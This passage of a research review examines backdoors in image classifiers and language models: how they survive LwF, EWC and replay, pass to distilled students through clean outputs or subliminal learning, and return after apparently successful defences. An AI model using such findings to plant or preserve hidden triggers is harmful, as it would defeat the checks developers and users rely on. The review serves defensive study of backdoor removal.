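| Trigger tuned for a high initial success rate | 100 / 91 / 15 | 100 / 4 / 17 | 100 / 77 / 29 |
| Planted by editing the weights | 69 / 48 / 51 | 53 / 54 / 52 | 49 / 53 / 55 |
| Trigger chosen to agree with clean training | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

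Some of these cases do not test replay, because clean fine-tuning had almost removed the backdoor before replay began. Where an ordinary data-poisoning backdoor was still strong at that point, attack success fell during replay, from 91% to 15% in one model and from 77% to 29% in another. Attack success for the backdoors planted by editing weights stayed near 50%, but in the two larger models it had been just as steady before replay began. Cui and colleagues report no runs without replay for any of the ordinary backdoors, so replay may have slowed the decline of those backdoors somewhat. Their claim that preservation methods strengthen a backdoor has direct support only for the backdoor they designed to last.

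*BadGCL* (2026), a study of graph neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion by theory. It shows that the backdoor loss after later training is at most the sum of the clean loss on the first task, the amount by which the preservation method lets that loss grow, and several terms that the attacker makes small in advance. When those terms are small, protecting the first task also protects the backdoor. For an ordinary backdoor they may be large, and the limit is then too loose to predict whether the backdoor survives.

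### LwF and EWC on backdoored image classifiers

Researchers have tested LwF and EWC on backdoored image classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks. An early study, *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020), showed that an attacker could use a backdoor to lower at will the accuracy of a network trained with EWC.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven continual-learning methods, including LwF and EWC. The main experiments used ten tasks made from the same handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. The researchers added a small checkerboard to some of the pictures in one task and gave those pictures a wrong label. They then measured accuracy on pictures with this trigger, which falls when the backdoor works. With EWC, poisoned pictures amounting to 0.1% of the first task's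 data reduced average accuracy on triggered pictures to 14.5% by the end of the sequence, about 80 percentage points below that of an unattacked network. The backdoor therefore still worked after clean training on the nine later tasks.

Deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to generate images that resemble the old data, so the data itself does not have to be stored. In these experiments, that network also learned to generate the trigger, and added it to digits from a later task whose real images were all clean. A developer who generates replay data from a poisoned source may therefore keep supplying the model with triggered images.

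The backdoors were weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the networks also forgot far more of the legitimate tasks. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the networks forgot the backdoor along with those tasks. This would fit the idea that backdoors last longer when old behaviour is better preserved, but they tested only replay methods on these datasets, which also differ from the digit data in many other ways.

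A later study, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024), tested backdoors with a specific planted answer on six methods: LwF, EWC, DGR, synaptic intelligence (SI), XdG and A-GEM. SI penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does, but measures their importance during training. XdG gives each task its own subset of neurons. A-GEM stores old examples and uses them to restrict each update. In most experiments the attacker poisoned the first task, and the network then learned four to nine more tasks.

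Guo and colleagues say that ordinary backdoors do not persist under LwF. In their example, a ResNet-18 first labels a triggered picture of a dog "cat", as the attacker intended, but labels it "dog" again after two or three new tasks. This happens with each of three well-known backdoors, including BadNets. Their averages suggest a slower decline, however. Over the five tasks of the CIFAR-10 experiment, the three backdoors had average attack success rates of 75%, 74% and 73%, but a backdoor that had stopped working completely by the fourth task could average at most 60%. LwF therefore seems to have left these backdoors weakened but still active on many pictures.

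They also built a backdoor to last, and it did much better. After clean training on the later tasks, its attack success was between 84% and 93% under LwF and between 85% and 93% under EWC, across two networks and three datasets. The other methods gave similar results. On average, attack success was about 91% for the four methods that restrict changes and about 90% for the two that use old or generated data. (A second backdoor in the paper goes on interfering with the training of later tasks, so its survival says nothing about clean training.)

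Attack success can be high even when a method protects old skills poorly. On the shuffled digits, networks trained with DGR had a clean accuracy of only 26% to 35%, but an attack success rate of 91%. A badly damaged network may often give the planted answer even without the trigger, so part of that 91% may not come from the backdoor. The amount of weight change was also a poor guide to how well the backdoor survived. In a small network trained on digits, the weights moved more than twice as far with A-GEM as with EWC, by the paper's measure, but the long-lasting backdoor survived about equally well under both.

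Neither study trains the same backdoored network on the same new tasks without a preservation method, which is the comparison a defender most needs. The studies therefore show that a backdoor can survive training with LwF and EWC, but not that either method helped it survive. Neither study tests LwF on a language model. Guo and colleagues did plant a word trigger in BERT, and it kept an average attack success of 93.4% over ten tasks, but they used XdG as the preservation method.

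These experiments also differ from a repair, in which a defender fine-tunes a suspect model on its own task. Learning new classes or new kinds of picture requires the weights to change, whereas a model fine-tuned on its own task has much less error left to correct. In a repair, LwF could therefore keep the model closer to its starting point than it did in these experiments.

### What a teacher's outputs carry

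Researchers have also studied output matching separately from LwF by training students without a backdoor to match a backdoored teacher's outputs on clean inputs. If the backdoor then appears in a student, the student must have learned it from those outputs.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, planted a backdoor in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B that makes the models refuse requests containing a trigger. These backdoored models served as teachers and refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. The students were ordinary released models of the same size or smaller. Each student trained for three passes on 3,000 items, which were either general questions from the public Dolly dataset or sequences of numbers and included no backdoor examples. Some students trained on text the teacher had written, and others learned to match the teacher's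 probabilities at each token.

Training on the teacher's text passed on almost none of the backdoor. These students refused between 0% and 5.5% of triggered prompts, averaging 1.7%, compared with 2.2% for the same models before distillation. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 20.5% on average. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts they refused, first for students trained on questions and then for those trained on number sequences.

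| Trigger | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words | 69.0 / 9.0 | 19.0 / 6.5 | 85.5 / 2.0 | 56.5 / 2.5 |
| Made-up word "BadMagic" | 16.5 / 8.0 | 11.0 / 6.5 | 41.5 / 10.5 | 17.0 / 5.5 |
| Number 86465 | 10.5 / 7.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 44.0 / 35.0 | 27.0 / 12.5 |
| Number 19152 | 17.0 / 15.0 | 7.0 / 8.5 | 46.0 / 16.0 | 22.5 / 7.5 |

The student that refused most often with the trigger, on 85.5% of prompts, refused only 4% of the same prompts without it, so it had acquired a backdoor rather than a general tendency to refuse. Most of the figures come from a single run, so small differences between them are not reliable evidence.

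The students usually refused in their own words. None reproduced the teacher's planted sentence exactly, so a search for that sentence would have given every student an attack success rate of 0%. Mansurov and colleagues noticed the transfer because they used another model to check whether each answer was a refusal. A defender who checks a distilled model for a known phrase could easily miss an inherited backdoor.

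The most effective trigger depended on what the students trained on. When they trained on questions, the common-word trigger passed on an average refusal rate of 57.5%, compared with 22% to 23% for each of the others. When they trained on number sequences, it did worst, at 5%, while the two number triggers averaged 15% and 12%. Common words occur in questions and digits occur in number sequences, so a backdoor seems to pass more easily when parts of its trigger occur in the clean data. Much of the number triggers' advantage comes from one result, the 35% for Gemma-4B.

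An invented example shows how a student can learn a backdoor from questions that contain only parts of the trigger. Suppose that a teacher's odds of refusing an ordinary question are 1 to 1,000, and that each of three trigger words multiplies these odds by ten. With one of the words, the odds are 1 to 100, so the teacher still almost always answers. With all three, the odds are even. A student that learns the tenfold effect of each word from questions containing only one will also refuse about half the time when all three appear.

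This effect mostly doesn't show up in text written by the teacher. If 300 of the 3,000 questions contain one of the words, the teacher refuses only about three of them, while its probabilities show the tenfold increase on all 300. But sampled answers follow the teacher's probabilities on average, so training on the answers or on the probabilities pushes the student in the same direction, and sampling mainly adds noise. A much larger set of sampled answers might therefore pass on more of a backdoor than the 3,000 did.

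De Muri and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the distillation data. They removed every example containing any of the trigger words, then gradually put the examples back. The more of these examples they restored, the stronger the backdoor the student inherited. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one trigger word, which were by far the most common.

Attack success stayed below 6% in students matched to six Llama 2 teachers with backdoors from earlier research. Five of these teachers provide only weak evidence that students don't inherit backdoors, because their own attack success rates were only 10% to 37%. The sixth provides better evidence, since attack success was 93.3% in the teacher and 2.0% in the student. With triggers made of common words, a backdoor that switches the answer to French had an attack success rate of 49.7% in a Qwen student, 62.8% in a Llama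 2 student and 68.6% in a Mistral student whose teacher was a Llama 2 model. For a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, the inherited behaviour was less specific to the trigger. A Qwen student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 45.3% of requests without it.

Mansurov and colleagues' results for rare triggers are harder to reconcile with these low rates. Their student models inherited some of the backdoor even when its trigger was a made-up word, with refusal rates of up to 41.5%. One possible reason is that language models split unusual words into smaller pieces, which may occur in ordinary text. The two groups also used different models and planted different behaviours, and any safety-trained student can already refuse requests.

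The same thing happens in image classifiers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used clean pictures to distil backdoored ImageNet classifiers (the teachers) into smaller networks (the students). Four familiar backdoors had attack success rates of 96% to 100% in the teachers and below 1% in the students. Two others use visual patterns that many clean pictures already contain, one in a small region and one spread over the whole image. These still had success rates of 95% to 99% in the students.

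The researchers then identified the internal channels that contributed most to each attack. In the four familiar backdoors, these channels contributed little on clean pictures, ranking no higher than the 22nd percentile. In the other two, they ranked between the 28th and 79th percentiles. This supports the theory that clean training affects a backdoor through the features that clean and triggered inputs share.

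### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. The term comes from a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues. According to Mansurov and colleagues, that paper found that a student model can pick up a teacher's behavioural traits from number sequences the teacher generated, even after filtering, but only if both models come from the same base model. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) later attributed the effect to a small set of tokens at which the teacher's choices diverge, and Blank and colleagues (2026) attributed it to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

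The linearised network from the theory suggests why a shared starting point could matter. Let both models start at θ_0, and let d = θ_T − θ_0 be the change that gave the teacher its trait. If Φ contains the features of the distillation inputs, one step of matching the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

Δθ = η ΦᵀΦ d

The component of this step along d has the same sign as

Δθ · d = η ‖Φd‖²

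which is never negative. So matching outputs on any inputs, however unrelated, either moves the student towards the teacher's weights or has no effect along that direction. If the two models started from different weights, their features would differ and this guarantee would disappear.

A step towards the teacher does not necessarily give the student the teacher's backdoor. It changes the student's output on a triggered input x by η φ(x)ΦᵀΦ d, which is zero if x shares no features with the distillation inputs. A broad trait affects the teacher's outputs on many inputs, so it can pass to the student through more of them. Mansurov and colleagues use the two published explanations to make a similar argument, that a backdoor leaves the teacher's outputs almost unchanged when the trigger is absent.

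For comparison, teachers were also trained on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Training Qwen3-0.6B on number sequences from such a teacher raised its score from 50.0% to 56.3%, whereas sequences from a teacher without that training lowered it to 47.4%. The same kind of data did not transfer the refusal backdoor at all. But this student is smaller than its teacher and cannot share its weights, so the gain is hard to reconcile with the finding that subliminal learning needs a common base model.

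The refusal experiment gives some support to the idea that a shared starting point helps a student inherit a backdoor. Among students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on questions, the student the same size as its teacher inherited more of the backdoor than the smaller student in all eight comparisons. But size alone could explain this, since a larger student can imitate its teacher more closely. De Muri and colleagues' Mistral student inherited a backdoor from a Llama 2 teacher, so a shared starting point is not necessary when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

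### From a new student to LwF

The students in these experiments start without a backdoor, so they can acquire it only from the teacher's outputs. In LwF, the student already has the backdoor and keeps it unless training removes it. A backdoor that fails to pass to a new student may therefore still survive LwF. The failure shows only that matching outputs on clean data does little to preserve the backdoor.

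The formula for subliminal learning also applies to LwF. Once training on the new labels has moved the student, d points from the student back to the old weights, and in the linear model the distillation term never pushes the student further away from them. This holds even on clean inputs, but whether the distillation term restores the backdoor depends on the features that clean and triggered inputs share.

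The earlier two-weight example, in which the second weight (the trigger weight) carries the backdoor, shows how transfer and preservation are related. A new student starts from (1, 0), which gives the correct output of 1 and has no backdoor. It then learns to match the suspect model, whose weights are (1, −3), on one clean example. Plain fine-tuning and LwF start from the suspect weights and use the correct label. The table shows the final trigger weight for increasing amounts of the trigger feature in the clean example.

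| Trigger feature in the clean example | New student | Plain fine-tuning | LwF, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | −2.88 | −2.94 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | −2.40 | −2.70 |

In this model, the new student inherits exactly as much of the trigger weight as plain fine-tuning would remove, and LwF preserves half of that amount. LwF protects a backdoor more than plain fine-tuning does only to the extent that clean outputs can also pass the backdoor on. The model helps interpret the transfer experiments, but real networks do not follow it exactly.

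Lee, Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned their backdoored teachers on 1% of the clean data, which allows a comparison in real networks. The table gives attack success for their ResNet-50 teacher, a ResNet-18 student distilled from it, and the same teacher after fine-tuning.

| Backdoor | Teacher | New student | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| WaNet | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
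| Blended | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Reflection | 97.7% | 0.8% | 92.3% |
| Common pattern, small region | 100.0% | 96.2% | 35.2% |
| Common pattern, whole image | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

The Blended and reflection triggers did not pass to a new student but survived fine-tuning almost intact in the model that already had them, so a defender who relied on the distillation result would badly underestimate them. In a ResNet-18 teacher, by contrast, fine-tuning cut the whole-image backdoor from 100% to 3.0% and lowered accuracy by more than 13 points, while a student distilled from the same teacher inherited the backdoor at 99.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of starting weights, because the student and the fine-tuned model also differed in loss, training length and amount of data.

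One of their experiments varies the weight on distillation relative to true labels, which LwF sets with λ. Lowering the distillation weight from their usual 0.7 to 0.5 reduced the transfer of the small-region backdoor from 94.8% to 52.5%, but that of the whole-image backdoor only from 99.0% to 94.8%. If the two weights add up to 1, as is common, 0.5 corresponds roughly to λ = 1 in LwF, leaving aside the different temperatures. Because the effect can differ so much between backdoors, a defender using LwF cannot rely on a lower λ to stop the method from protecting one.

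## Tests of what remains after a backdoor stops firing

A model can stop giving the planted response and still keep most of what produced it. Attack success can fall to zero when the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the planted one. In the two-weight example, EWC training that fits the new label exactly ends at weights (1.3, −1.5), while a clean model has (1, 0). Suppose the backdoor fires when the triggered output is below −1. The EWC-trained model outputs −0.5, so its attack success is zero, but half of the original trigger weight remains. If both models then train towards the planted output of −2.6 at a learning rate of 0.1, the backdoor fires after one step in the EWC-trained model and after three in the clean one.

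Researchers use reactivation tests to look for this kind of head start in real networks. In the most common test, experimenters who know the trigger briefly retrain the treated model on clean examples mixed with a few poisoned ones, then measure attack success again. They also give a clean model the same training. If the backdoor returns in the treated model but does not take hold in the clean one, the treatment did not fully remove it.

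A query test measures whether slight changes to triggered inputs bring the planted answer back, without changing the weights. It also needs a clean model for comparison, because slight changes can make almost any image classifier misclassify an input. A third test checks whether the model's internal activations on triggered inputs are more like those of the backdoored model or those of a clean one. All three tests require the trigger, so researchers can use them to compare treatments, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot run them on a suspect model.

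### Retraining treated models

Min, Qin and colleagues ran the retraining and query tests on image classifiers that had been through backdoor defences in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They planted four backdoors, one at a time, in a ResNet-18 by poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, and treated each model with five published defences. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. The table shows averages over the four backdoors.

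| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success after treatment | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Real trigger with correct labels | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning towards a flat region) | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructing the trigger) | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
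| I-BAU (training on altered pictures) | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Clean accuracy and attack success, the two usual measures, did not reveal that the backdoors could return. Feature Shift Tuning had the best results on both among the five defences, yet its backdoors came back almost completely. The method moves the classifier weights away from their backdoored values, so a large change in the last layer is evidently not enough to prevent a backdoor from returning.

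Backdoors did not always return so strongly. In a ResNet-50 treated with I-BAU, the attack success rate of BadNets reached only 18% after retraining. When the original poisoning rate was 1%, a Blended backdoor treated with ANP stayed at 0.8%, below the clean model's 2.8%. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect real removal, but it is not enough on its own to establish it.

The result also depends on how many poisoned pictures the retraining includes. Min and colleagues kept the number very small because twice as many BadNets pictures would significantly raise attack success in a clean model too. The two-weight example has the same limitation, since the test can distinguish the treated model from the clean one after one step but not after three.

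In the query test, attack success on triggered pictures rose by an average of 66 percentage points across the five defences. The same changes had little effect on clean models or on pictures without the trigger. An earlier version of the test had also caused errors in the clean model, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this.

### A treatment designed to prevent reactivation

Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the tests in 2026 with a wider range of backdoors. For their overview of three established defences (BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, which also trains on altered pictures), they state that attack success returned to above 80% in most cases. But in their detailed results for ten backdoors in a ResNet-18, attack success after retraining exceeded 80% in 12 of the 30 combinations of defence and backdoor.

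Their own method, BI-BAU, follows from their theoretical condition for complete removal, and alternates between two steps. The first step alters clean pictures so that they act like triggered ones. For a picture x of class y, the program looks for a slightly changed version x̃ that the backdoored model assigns to the wrong class. To keep the picture's ordinary meaning, it also tries to keep this distillation term small:

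α KL(p_θ(x̃) ‖ p_b(x)) + (1 − α) CE(p_θ(x̃), y)

Here p_θ contains the probabilities from the model under repair, p_b contains the probabilities from the frozen backdoored model, and CE is the usual loss on the correct label. The term is small when the repaired model's output on the altered picture is close to the backdoored model's output on the original. As in LwF, the backdoored model is the teacher, but here its outputs guide the changes to the pictures instead of directly constraining the weights.

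In the second step, the model learns to classify the altered pictures correctly, under an EWC penalty computed on clean pictures. The method also minimizes a term that works in the opposite direction:

1 / (1 + (θ − θ_b)ᵀ F_u (θ − θ_b))

θ_b is the backdoored model's weights, and F_u is the Fisher information computed on the altered pictures. This term falls as the weights that matter for those pictures move away from their backdoored values.

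The next table gives averages over the ten backdoors, using the version of BI-BAU that does not require knowledge of the planted class. PAM is a defence that Min and colleagues designed to prevent reactivation.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success after treatment | After retraining | In the query test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Real trigger with correct labels | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
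| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

BI-BAU left much less to reactivate than the other defences and nearly matched training with the real trigger, but it lowered clean accuracy by six points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, clean accuracy fell from 47.8% to 36.3%. Attack success after retraining averaged 31.9% and reached 96.7% for the SIG backdoor. The researchers also designed attacks against their own method by making the network represent triggered and ordinary pictures similarly. Attack success after retraining was only 7.7% in this test, but BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by 17.6 points.

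The results also benefited from settings chosen by backdoor type, which a real defender would not know. For the five backdoors that are hardest to separate from the legitimate task, the researchers used a learning rate five times as high and an EWC penalty a hundred times weaker. The weaker penalty makes sense if those backdoors share weights with the legitimate task, since a strong penalty would then preserve the backdoor along with the task.

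Even after training with the real trigger, retraining brought the Refool backdoor, which uses reflections as its trigger, to 70.8% in the detailed results. Those results include no clean model for comparison, so the retraining may have planted the backdoor afresh.

### Looking at internal activations

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also used an inspection score that Mingli Zhu, Siyuan Liang and Baoyuan Wu proposed in 2024. It takes the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model and compares their activity on poisoned images, layer by layer, between the treated and backdoored models. After rescaling, a clean model scores about 0.12 and the untreated backdoored model about 0.88.

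A low score, which suggests that a backdoor has been removed, is not good evidence that it will stay gone. On the seven backdoors with published scores, SAU averages 0.12 and BI-BAU 0.11, but after retraining, attack success for the same backdoors averages 80% with SAU and 10% with BI-BAU. A backdoor with a high score may also fail to return. ANP's score for BadNets is 0.62, which suggests that much of the backdoor remains, but retraining raised attack success to only 3.6%. The scores and the retraining results come from different runs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

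Traces of a trigger inside a model do not prove that the backdoor still works. Huang and colleagues found signs of the original trigger in the middle layers of a language model that had gone back to answering normally, but they did not test whether those traces made the backdoor easier to restore.

### Does staying close leave more to reactivate?

If reactivation becomes harder as a model moves further from its backdoored state, LwF and EWC could both leave a backdoor easier to revive even when attack success is zero.

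Min and colleagues mixed the treated and backdoored weights in different proportions and measured attack success for each mixture. With most defences, attack success had passed 20% by the time the backdoored weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. With real-trigger training, it stayed low until their share exceeded 80%. They conclude that ordinary defences stop too close to the backdoored model. However, the mixtures measure only the fraction of the distance back to the backdoored weights at which the backdoor returns, and that distance can differ between defences.

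PAM gives more direct evidence. It trains on clean pictures and pictures with a reconstructed trigger. At each update, it computes the gradient at a point shifted a distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger. The correction therefore continues after the current model stops giving the planted answer. Min and colleagues varied ρ for a Blended backdoor.

| Shift ρ | Clean accuracy | Attack success after treatment | Attack success after retraining |
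|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A larger shift made the backdoor much harder to revive but lowered clean accuracy by two points. The direction of the shift also seems to matter. When the researchers used the same reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM, which shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, attack success after retraining averaged 97%, compared with 4.6% for PAM. But PAM did much worse in Zhu, Wei and colleagues' tests, where the success rate of the BadNets attack returned to 58%. It was 4% or less in Min and colleagues' experiments, which also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

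The best estimate of how strongly distance predicts reactivation comes from language models that had unlearned facts, not backdoors. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the forgotten material 30 treated models recovered after brief retraining. The rank correlation between recovery and the total distance the weights had moved was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved further always recovered less. Without the models treated by the researchers' own method, the correlation was only −0.10, and among the larger models it was slightly positive.

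A measure of which weights had changed did better, with a correlation of −0.78, or −0.74 when Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' own method is excluded. The measure is high when the changes fall on weights that are more active for the forgotten material than for the material the model should keep. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues explain that training on retained material produces almost no gradient for these weights, so it does not undo the changes. The measure mainly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them a little, and it ranks the latter poorly.

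*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a linearised model. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions that account for most of the variation in the model's internal features, and those changes are the easiest for retraining to reverse. The type of change therefore matters at least as much as its size.

A model whose outputs match a clean model's may still retain part of the backdoor. Lee and colleagues found that student models with nearly identical outputs relearned a skill at very different speeds, depending on their starting weights.

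The most direct evidence on preservation methods is an ablation of BI-BAU on four backdoors. Zhu, Wei and colleagues started from plain training on altered pictures, then added the two terms that protect the legitimate task (distillation and EWC), the two that target the backdoor, or all four.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success after treatment | After retraining | In the query test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
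| Training on altered pictures | 85.1% | 5.3% | 65.7% | 32.8% |
| With preservation terms | 87.1% | 10.2% | 74.6% | 41.0% |
| With removal terms | 80.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| With both | 84.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 2.1% |

On their own, the preservation terms raised clean accuracy by two points but left more of the backdoor to reactivate. Added to the removal terms, they recovered more than three points of clean accuracy without making reactivation easier. This agrees with the ablation of FIP, in which an EWC-like penalty repaired damage to the legitimate task while another term removed the backdoor. The experiment does not separate distillation from EWC, and its distillation term differs from LwF's. Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu, Wei and colleagues ran reactivation tests on LwF, SEAM, FIP, D3 or attention distillation.

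### Whether reactivation matters in practice

If an attacker controls the weights of a treated model, it is largely unimportant that the old backdoor returns easily, because the attacker could retrain the model to plant a new one. Reviving a backdoor takes fewer poisoned examples than planting one, but planting one is not difficult either.

Retraining gives evidence of what a defence failed to remove, even if no attacker would retrain the model. In Min and colleagues' main experiment, the same retraining left clean models with an average attack success rate of 2.7%, but raised the rate to between 84% and 98% in models treated with ordinary defences.

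Zhu, Wei and colleagues also point to attackers who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Such attackers cannot plant a new backdoor, so a leftover one would give them an ability they otherwise lack. But the "query test" is weaker evidence for this threat than its name suggests, because Min and colleagues found the input changes using a copy of the treated model that they had retrained on poisoned pictures, which requires the weights. When they tried changes developed for one defence on models treated with others, attack success averaged 32%. This is closer to what an outsider might achieve, and still a substantial rate for a backdoor that had apparently been removed.

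A backdoor can also return without an attacker. The Llama backdoors that pirate training had suppressed came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. A developer who adapts a treated model to a new task could accidentally revive a backdoor the same way. Both Min and colleagues and Zhu, Wei and colleagues always included poisoned pictures in their retraining, so their results do not show how often clean training alone would revive a backdoor in an image classifier.
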